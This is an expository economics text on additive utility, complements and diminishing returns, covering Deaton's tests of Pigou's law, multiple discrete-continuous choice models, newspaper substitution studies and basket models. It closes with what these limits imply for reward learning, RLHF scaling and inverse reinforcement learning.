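The left side is the marginal utility of good i, and λ is the marginal utility of money, which is the utility the household would gain from one more dollar. Because utility is additive, the left side depends only on the quantity of good i.

Suppose a 1 per cent rise in income lowers λ by 2 per cent. Prices haven't changed, so the marginal utility of every good must also fall by 2 per cent. If a good has an income elasticity of 1.6, the household buys 1.6 per cent more of it, and this increase lowers its marginal utility by 2 per cent. An increase of 0.8 per cent would lower it by about 1 per cent.

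Suppose income stays the same and the price of that good rises by 1 per cent. If the good takes up only a small part of the budget, λ hardly changes, so the good's marginal utility must rise by about 1 per cent. For that to happen, the consumer must buy about 0.8 per cent less. The own-price elasticity is about −0.8, or −0.5 times the income elasticity. For a good with an income elasticity of 0.4, the same steps give an own-price elasticity of about −0.2.

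In general, additivity implies that

own-price elasticity ≈ φ × income elasticity

where φ is the same negative number for every good. It is 1 divided by the percentage change in λ when income rises by 1 per cent. Deaton reports −2 as the central estimate of that change in additive models, which makes φ equal to −0.5. He calls the rule Pigou's law, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed it in 1910.

The exact formula includes the good's share of the budget, sᵢ. Writing eᵢ for the income elasticity and eᵢᵢ for the own-price elasticity, it is

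eᵢᵢ = φeᵢ − sᵢeᵢ(1 + φeᵢ)

If each of the two goods above takes 2 per cent of the budget, their exact own-price elasticities are −0.806 and −0.206, so the approximation is close. The elasticity of demand for good i with respect to the price of another good j is −eᵢsⱼ(1 + φeⱼ). Additivity was so convenient because the budget shares, the income elasticities and φ are enough to calculate all 144 price elasticities for twelve goods. As a result, however, the estimated price responses come largely from data on income.

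Pigou's law is hard to believe for goods with close substitutes. If two brands of butter are similar, a small rise in the first brand's price sends many shoppers to the second, so the first brand's own-price elasticity is strongly negative. But richer households don't buy much more butter, so the first brand's income elasticity is low. The law rules out this combination.

Deaton's derivation also covers any increasing function of a sum, because what people buy depends only on how they rank the options. Evidence against Pigou's law is therefore evidence against every utility function that a change of scale could make additive. This evidence bears on whether household preferences are more like the bread example, which a logarithm makes additive, or the shoes example, which no change of scale can make additive.

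### Deaton's test on British spending

Deaton used data on British purchases of 37 kinds of non-durable goods from 1954 to 1970. He estimated a separate equation for each good, relating the logarithm of the quantity bought to the logarithms of real income and the good's relative price. These equations don't assume additivity, so a good's income and price elasticities can take any values. He then repeated the estimation with the same goods combined into eight broad groups.

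If Pigou's law were true, the goods with the highest income elasticities would have the most negative price elasticities. Deaton found a slight correlation in the opposite direction. When he imposed the law on the equations, statistical tests rejected it for many goods. The law fit the eight broad groups no better than the 37 detailed ones.

He then fitted the linear expenditure system to the same households' purchases. This time the estimated elasticities lay almost on a straight line, as Pigou's law requires. Since the data hadn't changed, the model produced this pattern.

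The additive model also produced some absurd results. It classed almost a quarter of the 37 goods as Giffen goods, which are inferior goods that people buy more of when the price rises. Such goods are very rare, if they exist at all. Deaton explains the error with an example that resembles British rail travel. Suppose demand for a good responds strongly to its price but only weakly to income. Its price rises faster than other prices, so people buy less of it each year even though they are getting richer. In an additive model, a strong price response requires a high income elasticity, which would imply growing sales. Sales are falling, so the best-fitting model has a negative income elasticity instead, and Pigou's law then makes the price elasticity positive.

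An economist could prevent this by forbidding negative income elasticities, but Deaton warns that the model would then fit the data extremely badly.

Deaton's single-good equations are crude, as he admits, and no consistent utility function could produce them exactly, so they would be weak evidence alone. But he had also tested additivity within a complete system of demand equations, using long-run British data. He separated Pigou's law from additivity's other restrictions on how goods substitute for each other, and the data rejected both. Earlier studies by other economists had rejected additivity too. Many economists had taken those results to mean only that additive models describe cross-price effects poorly, a flaw that seemed minor given the models' convenience. Deaton argues that the problem is much more serious because additivity also distorts own-price and income elasticities.

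### American food, estimated twice

Blanciforti and Green show how much the choice of model can change the conclusions. They used annual American data from 1948 to 1978 on four groups of food, and fitted the linear expenditure system and a more flexible alternative to the same figures. The alternative was the Almost Ideal Demand System, which Deaton and John Muellbauer had published in 1980. It models each good's share of spending as

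sᵢ = aᵢ + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ log pⱼ + cᵢ log(Y/P)

where P is an overall price index. The gᵢⱼ terms let the price of every good affect the share of every other, and cᵢ determines whether a good's share grows or shrinks as total spending rises. Nothing ties the price terms to the income terms.

The elasticities below are with respect to total food spending, so a "luxury" here is a food whose share of the food budget grows as that budget grows.

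| Food group | Spending elasticity, additive | Spending elasticity, flexible | Own-price elasticity, additive | Own-price elasticity, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, poultry and fish | 1.74 | 2.06 | −1.05 | −0.99 |
| Fruit and vegetables | −0.39 | 1.26 | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| Cereals and bakery | 0.87 | 0.42 | −0.61 | −0.80 |
| Dairy, eggs and other foods | 1.20 | 0.15 | −0.87 | −0.79 |

Dairy, eggs and other foods are a luxury in the additive model and a strong necessity in the flexible one. Fruit and vegetables change from an inferior good to a luxury. The additive model also gives them a positive price elasticity, making them a Giffen good, the same error Deaton had found in Britain. Blanciforti and Green write that many luxuries became necessities under the flexible system, but in their tables only one of the four groups does.

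Some of the labels are uncertain. The additive estimate of 1.20 for dairy, eggs and other foods and the flexible estimate of 1.26 for fruit and vegetables are both too imprecise to distinguish from 1. The flexible estimate of 0.15 for dairy, eggs and other foods is much more precise, and it is far below the additive estimate.

The additive results follow Pigou's law, as expected. The ratio of own-price to spending elasticity, ignoring the sign, stays between 0.60 and 0.82 across the four groups, but ranges from 0.21 to 5.35 in the flexible model.

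The linear expenditure system also implies that food becomes more of a luxury as countries get richer. A good's income elasticity in the model is bᵢ divided by its budget share, and food's share of spending falls as incomes rise. Blanciforti and Green consider this implication unrealistic.

Their flexible model also has weaknesses. If every price and income doubled, people could afford exactly what they could before, so their purchases shouldn't change. When Blanciforti and Green tested a simplified version of the model for this property, it failed for two of the four food groups. The flexible model also needs more data, because with twelve goods it has 88 free parameters, compared with 23 for the additive system. The results show that assuming additivity can change the conclusions a great deal, but they don't prove that the flexible estimates are right.

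### Measuring how quickly returns diminish

The models so far describe total spending on broad groups of goods. On a single shopping trip, though, people often buy several varieties of the same product, such as three flavours of yoghurt. Kim, Allenby and Rossi (2002) observed in *Modeling Consumer Demand for Variety* that standard choice models can't explain this. Those models assume linear utility, so they predict that a shopper will buy only one variety, just as the bread company's program bought only bread.

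Kim, Allenby and Rossi therefore gave each variety diminishing marginal utility. The first pot of strawberry yoghurt adds more than the second, so at some point a pot of vanilla becomes the better purchase. The general form of their utility function is a sum of terms ψᵢ(xᵢ + γᵢ)^αᵢ, where αᵢ is at most 1. Estimating the model was slow because it required simulating difficult integrals.

The transport researcher Chandra Bhat (2007), in *The Multiple Discrete-Continuous Extreme Value (MDCEV) Model*, developed a version with a simple formula for the probability of any combination of purchases. "Discrete" refers to which goods a person chooses and "continuous" to how much of each. Its utility function is

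u(x) = Σᵢ (γᵢ/αᵢ) ψᵢ [(xᵢ/γᵢ + 1)^αᵢ − 1]

The parameters are easier to understand from the marginal utility of good i:

ψᵢ (xᵢ/γᵢ + 1)^(αᵢ − 1)

At zero consumption, marginal utility equals ψᵢ, the value of the first small amount. A good with a low ψᵢ may never be worth buying. αᵢ sets how sharply marginal utility falls as consumption rises. If ψᵢ and γᵢ are both 1 and someone has three units, marginal utility is 1 when αᵢ is 1, 0.5 when αᵢ is 0.5, and close to 0.25 when αᵢ is near 0. When αᵢ is 1 for every good, the model is linear.

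The parameter γᵢ allows for people buying none of a good, and it stretches the good's marginal utility curve horizontally. When αᵢ approaches 0, γᵢ is the quantity at which marginal utility has dropped to half its starting value. So marginal utility halves at ten times the quantity for a good with a γᵢ of 10 as for one with a γᵢ of 1.

The parameters αᵢ and γᵢ measure diminishing returns, although researchers call them "satiation parameters". Marginal utility in this formula never reaches zero, so the model has no satiation point.

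Choice data rarely identify both αᵢ and γᵢ, because a curve that combines the two looks almost the same as a curve that uses only one. Bhat could not estimate both from data on the vehicles of 3,500 households in the San Francisco area. Researchers usually fix one and estimate the other. According to Dehmamy (2023), in *Identification in multiple discrete-continuous extreme value models*, price variation identifies these models only partially, and a model calibrated on price variation can't predict what a customer will do once their budget changes.

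Bhat describes a rival explanation for varied baskets, proposed by the economists Igal Hendel and Jean-Pierre Dubé, in which a shopper buys for several future occasions and will want only one variety on each. Someone who expects to want cola on Monday and lemonade on Tuesday buys both, even if a second cola would be as good as the first. A model that attributes all variety to diminishing returns would then overestimate the curvature of utility.

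Bhat's utility function can represent that three pots of yoghurt are less than three times as good as one, but it is still additive, so it can't represent that granola makes yoghurt better.

### Adding a term for each pair

Bhat, Castro and Pinjari (2015), in *Allowing for complementarity and rich substitution patterns in multiple discrete–continuous models*, extended the model to include interactions between goods. They multiplied the two goods' curves together and weighted the product, with a positive weight for complements and a negative one for substitutes. David Palma and Stephane Hess point out that the interaction has no upper limit, so a negative weight can make marginal utility negative at high levels of consumption, where the model is no longer valid. Estimates from one dataset may therefore be invalid for another where people consume more.

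Palma and Hess (2022), in *Extending the Multiple Discrete Continuous (MDC) modelling framework to consider complementarity, substitution, and an unobserved budget*, proposed an interaction that levels off. Each good keeps its own curve, ψᵢγᵢ log(xᵢ/γᵢ + 1), which is Bhat's with αᵢ at its limit of 0. Each pair of goods then adds

δᵢⱼ(1 − e^−xᵢ)(1 − e^−xⱼ)

This term is zero if a person consumes only one of the goods, and approaches δᵢⱼ when they consume plenty of both. The goods are complements if δᵢⱼ is positive and substitutes if it is negative, as defined by the bundle test.

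Palma and Hess applied the model to 2,826 days in the lives of 447 people. The "goods" were hours spent on activities outside the home, and the budget was 24 hours a day.

| Activity | Average hours on days with the activity | γ, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| School | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Leisure | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Private business | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| Shopping | 1.8 | 0.44 |

Leaving interactions aside, the marginal utility of shopping halves in less than 30 minutes, while that of work takes more than three hours to halve. The model treats every hour as a free choice, but employers usually decide how long a working day lasts, so this difference doesn't show that people enjoy work for longer than shopping.

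Palma and Hess estimated four interactions. Work and school are substitutes, with a δ of −0.021. Shopping, private business and leisure are complements in every pairing, with δ from 0.011 to 0.023, probably because people do all three on one trip to the city centre. These effects are modest. For a man who spends about 18 hours a day at home, combining an average amount of shopping with an average amount of leisure adds about as much utility as another 15 minutes at home.

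The complements don't show up in simple correlations. Every pair of activities had a correlation of zero or below, since an hour spent on one isn't available for another. Palma and Hess found the same three complements when they fitted a version of the model without the 24-hour budget.

Palma and Hess tested the models on days they had held back. The typical error in forecasts of the total time spent on each activity was 48 with the interaction terms and 115 for Bhat's additive model. Some of the improvement may come from the two models' different assumptions about random variation rather than from the interactions. The version without the budget had an error of 96.

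With other data, though, omitting the budget can make a model show complements that don't exist. Palma and Hess also analysed the spending of 10,460 Chilean households in twelve categories. When the model included each household's total spending, it showed several pairs of categories to be substitutes. Without that information, it mostly showed complements. Richer households spend more on nearly everything, so spending on restaurant meals and clothing rises together even if neither makes the other more valuable.

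The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the number of categories, and researchers often leave most of them out. The eleven Chilean categories besides household bills form 55 pairs, of which Palma and Hess kept only the most important. In *Analysing air transport connectivity in Africa through airline decisions*, Rajput, Zuidgeest and colleagues (2025) used the extended model to study how many seats airlines offer between African countries. Their γ is 0.40 for African airlines and 2.07 for Middle Eastern ones, which they interpret as African airlines offering fewer seats on the routes they serve. They left out all the interactions, which makes the model additive again. They assumed that airlines set their capacity independently of each other, which is a strong assumption about companies that compete for the same passengers.

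### The case for keeping additivity

Additive utility remains common partly because it is easy to work with. With an additive function, demand for a good depends on its own price, income and a single number that summarises all other prices. Fally (2018), in *Integrability and Generalized Separability*, accepts that Deaton's evidence counts against additive functions and works out which broader families of demand models keep this single-number summary without being additive. Tran and Mai (2023), in *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis*, model people who choose several items at once, such as library books. They set the utility of a combination to the sum of its items' utilities plus a random term, which keeps the method manageable despite the enormous number of possible combinations.

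Linear utility is sometimes accurate enough. The version of Palma and Hess's model that needs no budget assumes that money spent outside the category under study has constant marginal utility. This is reasonable for yoghurt, because buying it barely changes how much a household has left for everything else. In their simulations, this version's forecasts approached the full model's as the category's share of spending shrank.

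Additivity is more commonly defended for broad categories of goods, but it failed there too when Deaton tested it. The defence is plausible because broad categories such as food and housing meet different needs, so the value of one may depend little on the amount of the other. Two brands of butter, by contrast, are obviously substitutes. Deaton found that combining goods into broad groups produced fewer extreme errors, but his eight groups fit Pigou's law no better than his 37 detailed goods did.

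Scarce data are a better reason to assume additive utility. Twenty years of national statistics can support a model with 23 parameters more easily than one with 88, and a flexible model fitted to too little data may produce estimates that are mostly noise. Blanciforti and Green acknowledge that the linear expenditure system has fitted and predicted spending well in comparisons with non-additive models.

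A model that predicts demand well can still get elasticities wrong. In Deaton's rail example, the additive model correctly tracks the long decline in travel but gets the response to price backwards. A railway could use it to forecast passenger numbers while fares and incomes kept to their usual trends, but a railway that used it to set fares would conclude that raising them attracts passengers.

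## What can choices reveal about complementarity and satiation?

Researchers can use national spending data to show that additivity fails, but they need records of individual people's choices to find out which goods are complements. The obvious method, looking for goods that people often choose together, can mislead because the same people may want two goods that aren't complements, as with baby formula and diapers. Someone who reads two newspapers a day may find that each makes the other more interesting, or may just be keen on news.

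The difference matters when something changes, such as one of the two newspapers closing. If they are complements, the other will lose some readers, but if they only share an audience, the closure won't hurt the other and may even help it.

### The Washington Post and its website

Matthew Gentzkow studied this problem in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities* (2006) by asking whether the free website of the *Washington Post* was taking readers away from the printed paper. He used a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area between 2000 and 2003, who reported which papers they had read in the last 24 hours and in the last five weekdays. The study covers three products: the printed *Post*, its website and the printed *Washington Times*.

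Of the people who had read the website in the last 24 hours, 59 per cent had also read the printed *Post*, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, so the website appears at first to help the paper. Part of this difference comes from characteristics the survey recorded, such as education and income. Controlling for them cuts the correlation between reading the two from 0.10 to 0.04.

Gentzkow's model gives each person a utility for every combination of papers. For print and online, it is

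u(both) = u(print) + u(online) + Γ

where reading neither has a utility of 0. Γ is the difference between the two sides of the bundle test, so a positive Γ means complements and a negative Γ means substitutes. With two products, Gentzkow proves that the sign of Γ also settles the economists' definition in terms of prices. Suppose the website starts charging. If Γ is positive, some people were only just willing to read both rather than neither, and they now drop both, so print loses readers. If Γ is negative, nobody is in that position, but some people were undecided between print alone and online alone, and they now move to print.

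Survey answers alone can't determine Γ. With two products, they provide three independent numbers: the shares of people who read only print, only online, and both. The model has at least four unknowns: the average appeal of each product, Γ, and the correlation between people's tastes for the two. Either a high Γ or a high correlation can explain why many people read both. The same data fit a model in which the products are almost perfect substitutes and tastes for them are strongly positively correlated, and one in which they are almost perfect complements and tastes are strongly negatively correlated.

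Gentzkow distinguishes these explanations in two ways. The first uses something that makes one product more attractive without directly affecting the other. Price is the usual choice, but the website was free throughout, so Gentzkow uses whether people had internet access at work, whether they used the internet for work or education, and whether they had a fast connection at home. Internet access at work makes the website easier to read but not the printed paper. If the two are complements, people with access at work should therefore read more print than similar people without it. If the two merely share an audience, access should make no difference to print reading, and if they are substitutes, people with access should read less print.

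The second way is to watch the same person repeatedly. Someone who finds the two papers complementary will read both on some days and neither on others. A news addict who finds them interchangeable also reads both often, but tends to read them on different days. The survey's two time windows provide some of this information.

Even in a simple regression, the first method changes the sign of the result. In an ordinary regression with controls, people who read the website are 5 percentage points more likely to read the printed *Post*. When the regression uses only the differences in website reading that come from internet access and use, they are 41 points less likely to read it, though Gentzkow warns against taking the size of that second figure literally.

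The full model allows for tastes that the survey didn't record and for days of big news, when every paper becomes more attractive. It puts Γ for print and online at −1.29, with a standard error of 0.23. For a reader with given tastes, reading the website cuts the odds of also reading the printed *Post* that day to about 28 per cent of what they would otherwise be. Gentzkow also estimated the model without its allowances for differences between people:

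| Differences between people that the model includes | Effect of the website on daily print readers | Effect on yearly print profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | +51,897 | +$10.6 million |
| Recorded characteristics only | +25,655 | +$5.2 million |
| Recorded characteristics and unrecorded tastes | −26,822 | −$5.5 million |

All three versions use the same survey. Controlling for readers' recorded characteristics halves the website's apparent benefit to print, and also allowing for their unrecorded tastes turns it into a loss. The loss is modest, at 1.5 per cent of print readers, or about one for every fifteen people who read the website. If the website closed, 27 per cent of those who read only the website would switch to the printed *Post*, and 69 per cent would read none of the three papers.

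The result depends on some assumptions. People who enjoy reading may be more likely to get office jobs with internet access, which would make access a poor way to separate taste from interaction. That bias would push Γ upwards, though, and adding detailed controls for occupation and industry made the estimated substitution slightly stronger. Gentzkow acknowledges that two overlapping time windows are weaker than a record of daily choices, so the estimates depend more on the model's mathematical form than they would with better data. The near-zero estimate for the *Post* and the *Times* is weakly supported, because no variable in the survey makes the *Post* more attractive but not the *Times*.

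Γ also depends on products missing from the data. In one of Gentzkow's examples, watching CNN makes people want the printed paper and makes the website redundant. Nobody then reads both the paper and the website, so the model classes them as strong substitutes, although neither affects the value of the other. The estimate still correctly predicts the effect of a price change while CNN is on the air. But a system that treated Γ as a fact about the reader's values would be wrong if CNN closed.

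### Two hundred papers in Norway

A newer study shows that the problem remains hard even with much richer data. Garcia Pires, Skjeret and Thomassen (2025), in *Patterns of substitution among newspapers in Norway*, analysed a 2020 to 2022 survey of about 36,000 Norwegians. Respondents reported how often they read each of almost 200 newspapers, their politics, and their interest in ten kinds of news. Most Norwegians read several papers a week, and only 2.4 per cent read none. The study groups the papers and news sites into eight products, which can form 256 combinations, and keeps the 201 that more than a handful of people chose.

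Simple regressions again make most pairs look like complements. A rise of 10 percentage points in how often someone reads *Dagbladet* goes with a rise of 4.5 points in how often they read *VG*, another big national paper. Controlling for demographics, politics and interest in news lowers the 4.5 points only to 4.3.

Garcia Pires and colleagues then fitted a model with an interaction for each pair, much like Gentzkow's. They report that 25 of the 27 estimated interactions are negative, and conclude that newspapers are overwhelmingly substitutes. The largest exception is *VG* and *Dagbladet*, at +1.47. But the model also includes a term based on n, the number of papers a person reads, and part of that term is +0.471 × n². By the bundle test, the n² part adds 2 × 0.471, or 0.94, to the interaction of every pair. With that included, only two pairs are still substitutes: the large regional papers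 with local papers, and the large regional papers with *Aftenposten*, a national paper.

The model accounts for tastes only as far as the survey recorded them, and each person answered it only once. Gentzkow's middle version had the same limitation and produced an estimate with the wrong sign. If the questions failed to capture a general interest in news, that interest would produce this kind of positive interaction across all pairs. Most unrecorded shared tastes would hide substitution rather than create the appearance of it, so the Norwegian estimates give good reason to think that regional and local papers replace each other. They provide little evidence about whether *VG* makes *Dagbladet* more worth reading.

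### Five thousand supermarket products

With eight products, a researcher can estimate a separate interaction for each pair. Ruiz and colleagues fitted their basket model, SHOPPER, to data from a supermarket that sold 5,590 products, which form more than 15 million pairs. Most of those pairs appear together in few baskets or none.

SHOPPER gets round this by describing each product with two lists of 100 numbers. One list, α, holds the product's attributes, and the other, ρ, holds the attributes it goes well with. The model learns both from the baskets. A shopper fills a basket one item at a time, and the score of each candidate c is

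score(c) = ψ(c) + ρ(c) · (average of α over the items already in the basket)

The first term, ψ, covers the product's popularity, the customer's tastes, the price and the time of year. The second term covers interactions between products. If ρ for taco seasoning matches α for taco shells, putting shells in the basket raises the seasoning's score. About 1.1 million numbers therefore replace 15 million pair terms, and the model can predict that a new brand of seasoning goes with shells even if nobody has bought the two together.

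The data allow both of Gentzkow's methods. The shop changed its prices often, so the model can be used to test whether higher prices for shells reduce sales of seasoning. The data also cover 3,206 customers over an average of 178 trips each, which helps to separate a household's lasting tastes from the effect of what is in its basket that day. The model includes a seasonal term because shops may discount sweets at Halloween, when people would buy more of them anyway.

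A model in which shoppers pick one item at a time can mishandle complements. Suppose taco shells are unusually expensive. A shopper who thinks only about the next item may still pick up cheap seasoning and then find the shells too expensive. Real shoppers anticipate this, so Ruiz and colleagues add "thinking ahead" by including in each item's score the score of the best item to add after it. They tested this on simulated shoppers who always buy shells and seasoning together or not at all. On a trip with expensive shells, the model without thinking ahead gave seasoning a 17 per cent chance of being the first item in the basket. With thinking ahead, the chance fell to 6 per cent, the same as for the shells.

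The gain was smaller on real baskets, where thinking ahead raised the probability that the model gave to each item in a held-out basket by about 5 per cent on average. Interactions between items seem to matter more. Ruiz and colleagues compared SHOPPER with a recommender model that learns each customer's tastes but has no interactions. A version of SHOPPER with tastes and interactions, but no information on prices or seasons, gave held-out purchases about 19 per cent more probability. The two models also differ in other ways, and the comparison included no version of SHOPPER without interactions, so some of the 19 per cent may come from those other differences.

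The complements SHOPPER finds are mostly sensible. The top matches for soft taco tortillas are three brands of taco seasoning, and the top matches for hot dog buns are sausages. But the second-best match for a bottle of mustard is a pack of plastic forks. Shoppers probably buy both for the same barbecue, since mustard doesn't make forks more useful. The model has no term for the purpose of a trip.

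Substitutes are harder to find than complements because people rarely buy any particular product. Suppose two brands of mustard each appear in one basket in a thousand. If shoppers chose them independently, both would appear in one basket in a million, so the dataset's 570,878 baskets would be likely to contain one such basket or none. If the brands were perfect substitutes, the expected number would be zero, and no statistical method can distinguish these cases using co-purchases alone. Complements are easy to spot because they can appear together in a few hundred baskets when chance would produce one.

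Ruiz and colleagues instead look for products that play the same role in a basket. For each product, they calculate the probability of every other item when that product is the only thing in the basket, and they call two products "exchangeable" if these probabilities are similar. Two brands of taco shells, for example, both make salsa and beans more likely. Hot dogs and buns would also count as exchangeable, since both make ketchup more likely, so the method also requires that the two products not be complements. In most of the examples it finds substitutes, such as other tortillas for tortillas and other buns for buns. For mustard, however, it finds two other mustards and then ketchup, which many people want as well as mustard rather than instead of it.

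### What rankings leave open

Better data would fix many of these problems, but one would remain even if a learner knew exactly how a person ranks every possible outcome. The bread customer's utility, √(xy), and its logarithm, (ln x + ln y)/2, rank these boxes in the same order, and so does −1/(xy). Here are all three for boxes that hold one or four units of each good:

| Box (bread, cheese) | √(xy) | (ln x + ln y)/2 | −1/(xy) |
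|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (4, 1) | 2 | 0.69 | −0.25 |
| (1, 4) | 2 | 0.69 | −0.25 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 1.39 | −0.06 |
| Sum of first and last, minus sum of middle two | +1 | 0 | −0.56 |

Every column ranks the boxes in the same order, but the bundle test classifies the goods as complements in the first column, independent in the second and substitutes in the third. Rankings alone therefore can't determine which of these classifications is right. The sign in the last row corresponds to the sign of the cross-derivative, which measures how the marginal utility of bread changes as cheese increases. The cross-derivative is 1/(4√(xy)) for the first function, zero for the second and −1/(x²y²) for the third.

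Diminishing returns in a single good have the same problem. If someone always prefers more milk to less, then the quantity of milk, its square and its logarithm all rank the options correctly, even though they have constant, increasing and diminishing returns respectively. Choices can reveal a satiation point, however, because beyond it the person may prefer less to more. If someone rejects a soup in favor of a less salty one, that single choice shows that they have a satiation point for salt.

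Rankings can also be used to test whether any additive utility fits. The simplest requirement is independence, which means that a person's preference between levels of one attribute must not depend on the level of another. Preferences over the left and right shoes violate this requirement.

When more of everything is always better, independence holds automatically, and a subtler requirement called double cancellation comes into play. Suppose a traveller compares hotels by their stars for service and location:

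- service 2, location 1 beats service 1, location 2;
- service 3, location 2 beats service 2, location 3;
- service 1, location 3 beats service 3, location 1.

If the traveller adds up values, the first choice means that improving service from one star to two is worth more than the same improvement in location. The second choice means the same for improving from two stars to three. Together they imply that going from one star to three is worth more in service than in location, which the third choice contradicts. No additive function, or increasing function of an additive function, can produce these choices.

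With three or more attributes, an additive utility requires that the trade-off between any two not depend on the others. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that this condition is also sufficient, given some technical conditions such as continuity. Deaton's test of Pigou's law on British spending was an indirect test of this condition. Such tests can establish whether some scale exists on which the goods are independent, but they can't show that it is the right scale.

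### Why shopping data never contradict diminishing returns

Purchases reveal even less than full rankings, because a shopper picks only the best option from a budget. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem that applies to any finite list of a shopper's purchases, with the prices at the time, if the shopper spent the whole budget on each occasion. Suppose some utility function explains all the purchases, and under that function some small change always makes the shopper better off. Then a concave utility function that rises with every good explains them too.

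A concave function never bends upward, so it has no increasing returns, and one that always rises has no satiation point. So however many purchases the researcher collects, they can prove only that the shopper is inconsistent, not that the shopper has increasing returns or has had enough of something. Suppose bread costs $1 and cheese $2 one week, and the shopper spends $10 on two units of bread and four of cheese. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper buys four units of bread and two of cheese, again for $10. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so each basket looks strictly better than the other, which no utility function of the kind in the theorem can explain.

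The proof constructs the concave function. For each purchase i, it finds a utility level Uᵢ and a positive marginal utility of money λᵢ, and then defines

u(x) = the smallest, over all purchases i, of Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of x at the prices of purchase i − cost of what the shopper bought)

Each expression inside the minimum is a linear utility, whose graph is a plane. Taking the lowest of several planes at every point gives a surface that can bend only downward. If the purchases are consistent, suitable values of Uᵢ and λᵢ exist.

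Suppose a shopper likes either tea or coffee but hates having some of each, so that their utility is the larger of the two quantities. At any prices they spend everything on the cheaper drink. Someone with the linear utility x + y does the same, so a learner could never distinguish the two from their purchases. It could do so by asking them to compare bundles directly. The first shopper prefers both ten units of tea and ten units of coffee to five of each. A concave utility rules out that pair of answers, since it makes the mixture at least as good as the worse of the two extremes. A system that can ask its own questions can therefore learn about the shape of preferences in ways that no amount of market data would allow.

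### Three ways to fix the scale

To go beyond rankings, a learner needs an assumption about what equal steps in utility mean. One option is to measure utility in money, as Gentzkow does by assuming that each dollar a person doesn't spend on newspapers is worth the same to them. Suppose a shopper would pay at most $3 for taco shells alone, $1 for seasoning alone and $7 for both. Measured in dollars, the goods are complements, because $7 is more than $3 plus $1. Changing the scale would break the assumption that each dollar is worth the same. That assumption is reasonable for newspapers or tacos, but not for a house, because the buyer has much less money left afterwards.

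The *Post* data lack this yardstick because prices hardly changed for reasons unrelated to demand. Gentzkow therefore had to work backwards from the assumption that the *Post* had set its print price to maximise profit. The estimate that website readers gained benefits worth $45 million a year depends on that step, but the signs of the interactions and the loss of 27,000 readers don't.

Gambles provide another scale. Offer someone a coin toss with two boxes as prizes. In the first gamble, heads wins four units of bread and four of cheese, and tails wins one of each. In the second, heads wins four of bread and one of cheese, and tails the reverse. A person who maximises expected utility prefers the first gamble exactly when

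u(4, 4) + u(1, 1) > u(4, 1) + u(1, 4)

which is the bundle test. With the utility √(xy) they take the first gamble, with the logarithm they don't mind which they get, and with −1/(xy) they take the second. So the three functions that agree about every certain outcome describe people who behave differently under risk. The weakness of this method is that the answer mixes two things: how well bread and cheese go together, and how much the person dislikes ending up with little of both. Real people also break the rules of expected utility in well-known ways.

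Reward learners mostly use a third source, the noise in people's choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, how often people prefer one answer to another fixes the size of the gap in reward and not just its direction. But the scale comes from the assumed form of the noise. The same model is often written with a "strength" s in place of the reward r:

P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s = eʳ

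Suppose an answer has a reward of 0 with neither of two good features, 1 with either and 2 with both. The features are independent on the reward scale, because each adds 1 whether or not the other is present. The corresponding strengths, which are the exponentials of the rewards, are 1, 2.7, 2.7 and 7.4. On this scale the features are complements, because each adds more when the other is present. The two scales give identical predictions for every comparison, so no comparison data can favour one over the other.

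A system that picks the best available answer would behave the same with either scale. But RLHF trains a model to raise its average reward, which depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, so the choice of scale affects how the model trades a few excellent answers against many decent ones. RLHF normally uses r because it is convenient, and the people who compared the answers never expressed a view about which scale to use.

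### When the demonstrator wants variety

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, has similar limits. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might do best by spending half its time in each of two equally dusty rooms. A learner could try to explain this with a fixed reward for each minute in a room. If one room has the higher reward, the best behaviour is to stay there permanently. If the rewards are equal, every division of time is equally good. No fixed rewards therefore make an even split the only best behaviour. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* builds on a general result by Zahavy and colleagues that some concave objectives have a set of best behaviours that no fixed reward can match.

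The paper's proof that the standard method can rule out the true reward uses the example of a sea captain. Reaching port A gives the captain a reward of 10, port B 5 and port C 1, while sailing into shark-infested water gives −100. The best route leads past the sharks to A, but following it precisely takes mental effort that the tired captain would rather avoid. The captain therefore heads for B, where small mistakes do less harm. The standard method assumes that the captain's behaviour maximises the reward. Sailing to A would maximise the true reward, so the method rules that reward out, however many voyages it is given as data. Here the concavity comes from the captain's aversion to effort rather than from satiation, but the mathematics is the same.

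The proposed repair lets the reward for an action depend on the demonstrator's overall pattern of behaviour, so a minute in the first room can be worth less the more time the vacuum cleaner spends there. A reward function then counts as a possible explanation if, with the rewards held at their values for the observed pattern, no other behaviour would earn more. The true reward is again among the candidates, but so are very many others, because the condition doesn't restrict how rewards change when the pattern changes. Diminishing returns are a change of this kind, so a designer who wants to learn them must restrict the form of the reward function in advance or watch the demonstrator in several different environments. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

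Complements spread over time cause a related difficulty. Suppose a robot gets a reward for delivering coffee to an office. Visiting the office is worthless unless the robot has already visited the coffee machine, so a reward that depends only on the robot's current position can't describe the task. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) adds a state machine with three or four states to record what has already happened, and searches for the state machine that best explains an expert's behaviour. In one test, delivering strong coffee to the office was worth 2 and weak coffee 1. The expert sometimes made mistakes and earned 1.37 on average, while a robot trained on the inferred reward earned 2, the maximum. The learner was given the number of memory states and the possible reward values beforehand, and the worlds were tiny grids.

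### Score differences hide satiation

A rubric provides more information than a bare choice, since an AI judge can score each criterion on a scale such as 0 to 10. But a learner that keeps only the differences between answers' scores loses information about how close each answer is to fully meeting a criterion. For example, if two answers score 2 and 4 for accuracy and another two score 8 and 10, the difference is 2 in both cases, even though the first pair has much more room to improve.

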